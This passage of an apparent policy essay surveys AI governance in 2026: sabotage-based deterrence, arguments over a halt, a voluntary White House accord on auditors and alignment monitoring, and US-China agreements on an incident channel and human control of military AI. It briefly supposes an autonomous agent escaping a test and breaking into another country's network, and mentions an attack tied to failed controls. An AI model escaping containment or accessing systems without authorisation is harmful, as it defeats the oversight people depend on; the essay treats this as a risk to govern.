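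Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. They recommend that governments make their threats clear, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections, to make a crisis less likely to turn into war.

In the example above, sabotage would work like a penalty. Suppose a successful attack left the builder with 0.7, the same as a country that had fallen behind. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the threat would deter a country from building alone only if the attack were more than 40% likely to succeed.

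Critics doubt that governments could rely on such odds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND object to the nuclear comparison. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following this strategy would have to attack first, without knowing whether the attack would work or how the other side would respond. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments may watch chips and data centres but miss an advance in algorithms. They might also mistake a harmless project for a threat and attack it.

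The draft treaty discussed earlier also allows sabotage as a last resort, but it ties the threat to a published limit on training. Governments could more easily tell what would provoke an attack, though a rival could still misjudge whether someone had crossed the limit. Arnold's objection would still apply, because better algorithms make any such limit less effective.

Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote in an essay published on November 22, 2026, that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Deterrence between states does not reduce that danger once a project has built a superintelligence.

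### Is a halt untenable?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He considers the recipe for powerful AI so simple that it follows almost by itself from enough data and computing power. He argues that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and an agreement could not be meaningfully enforced.

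He proposed to slow the authoritarian countries instead, by denying them chips and the equipment to make them. The democracies could then use a lead of perhaps a few years to build AI more carefully, under shared laws that restrained their own companies. But American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals, and he blamed this on the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

His argument is stronger against a halt by the democracies alone than against an agreement that includes China, because his own plan assumes that China can't easily replace the chips it would lose. If so, the democracies have something valuable to offer or withhold, and a country that joined an agreement would find it harder to cheat. He also wrote that much stronger action might be justified if better evidence of danger appeared. The attack on Hugging Face came six months later, and by September he was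 calling for limits on the pace of progress, though still not for a halt.

Scher and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt is feasible. They agree with Amodei about acting alone, and estimate that an American pause would last only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might hold for a couple of years before another country caught up.

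Scher and colleagues therefore want those two countries to lead a coalition and bring in the others. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and countries that stayed out could face sanctions. They think the two countries' influence would attract nearly everyone. They admit that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will doesn't exist yet, and they suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

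Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent much smaller risks. But in the payoff example, building alone is still worth 1.35 at a 10% risk, so a government could believe the warning and still want to cheat. They would answer that extinction is far worse than falling behind, which means that 1.5 is much too high a value for winning. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about what governments want, which chip tracking and inspections can't settle.

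### What the White House has asked of companies

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal limits on AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

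Officials met the companies again on December 3 and set deadlines. According to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the end of December each company will hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls will monitor the alignment of the company's models and keep the models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by January 31, 2027.

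These promises address the kind of failure that led to the July attack, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have met the deadlines. But the accord doesn't limit what anyone may build, and a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and the government's goodwill. It may still help a future ban, because auditors who learn how to examine these companies could later do so under a binding rule.

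Trump doesn't want such a rule. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's term for all AI. He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

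VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI risks even while Trump was rejecting limits. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks excluded American controls on chip exports. At the White House four days later, President Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards, but Trump said he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

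The summit nevertheless produced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments also promised another exchange, by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese network, China might mistake this for deliberate sabotage, which is the kind of error critics of the deterrence proposal fear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the channel. But he told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments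 would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows.

Bessent hoped for more in November. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but public accounts of their meeting don't make clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

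After the meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule about agents. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, China's account says only that both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, and does not mention limits on military systems.

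It is also unclear whether the rule would require a commander to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rule does extend a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

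On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had rejected the idea in September and spoken against international regulation on November 19. His position can evidently change quickly, which should make people doubt confident predictions that the United States will never accept limits, and should make China doubt that the United States would keep to them.

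| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Supports human control of AI in general; its account does not mention military limits |
| Joint guardrails | Agreed, according to Trump | Agreed, according to Trump |
| International rules for AI | Opposes them | Wants a larger role in shaping them |
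| Limits on training or on building superintelligence | None agreed | None agreed |

China supports international rules on AI but may not accept a ban. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer ones develop their own capabilities. Spreading powerful open models would make a later ban on agents much harder to enforce.

Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reports that China has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it can still buy, because it is trying to develop its own, though Bessent believes China is many years behind.

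Amodei recommended the restrictions, and they may give American companies more time. They also encourage China to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors could not easily track. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in return for restraint, and both countries will find it harder to verify an agreement. An agreement that covered chips would avoid this, but the American side kept chips out of the September talks.

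### A pact led by other countries

Britain wants to bring more governments into the discussion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, from Trump in Miami this month. He hopes to use it to agree on common AI safety standards, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. An unnamed person familiar with the plans called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing".

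Burnham would still need the United States and China, and few people know what the pact would contain. He will probably avoid pressing the matter in Miami and begin with private talks. Common standards would fall well short of a ban, but they could at least establish which tests a dangerous model has to pass and who checks the results. He wants leaders to approve the pact in Manchester next November, almost a year away. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in a little over half that time if the United States paused.
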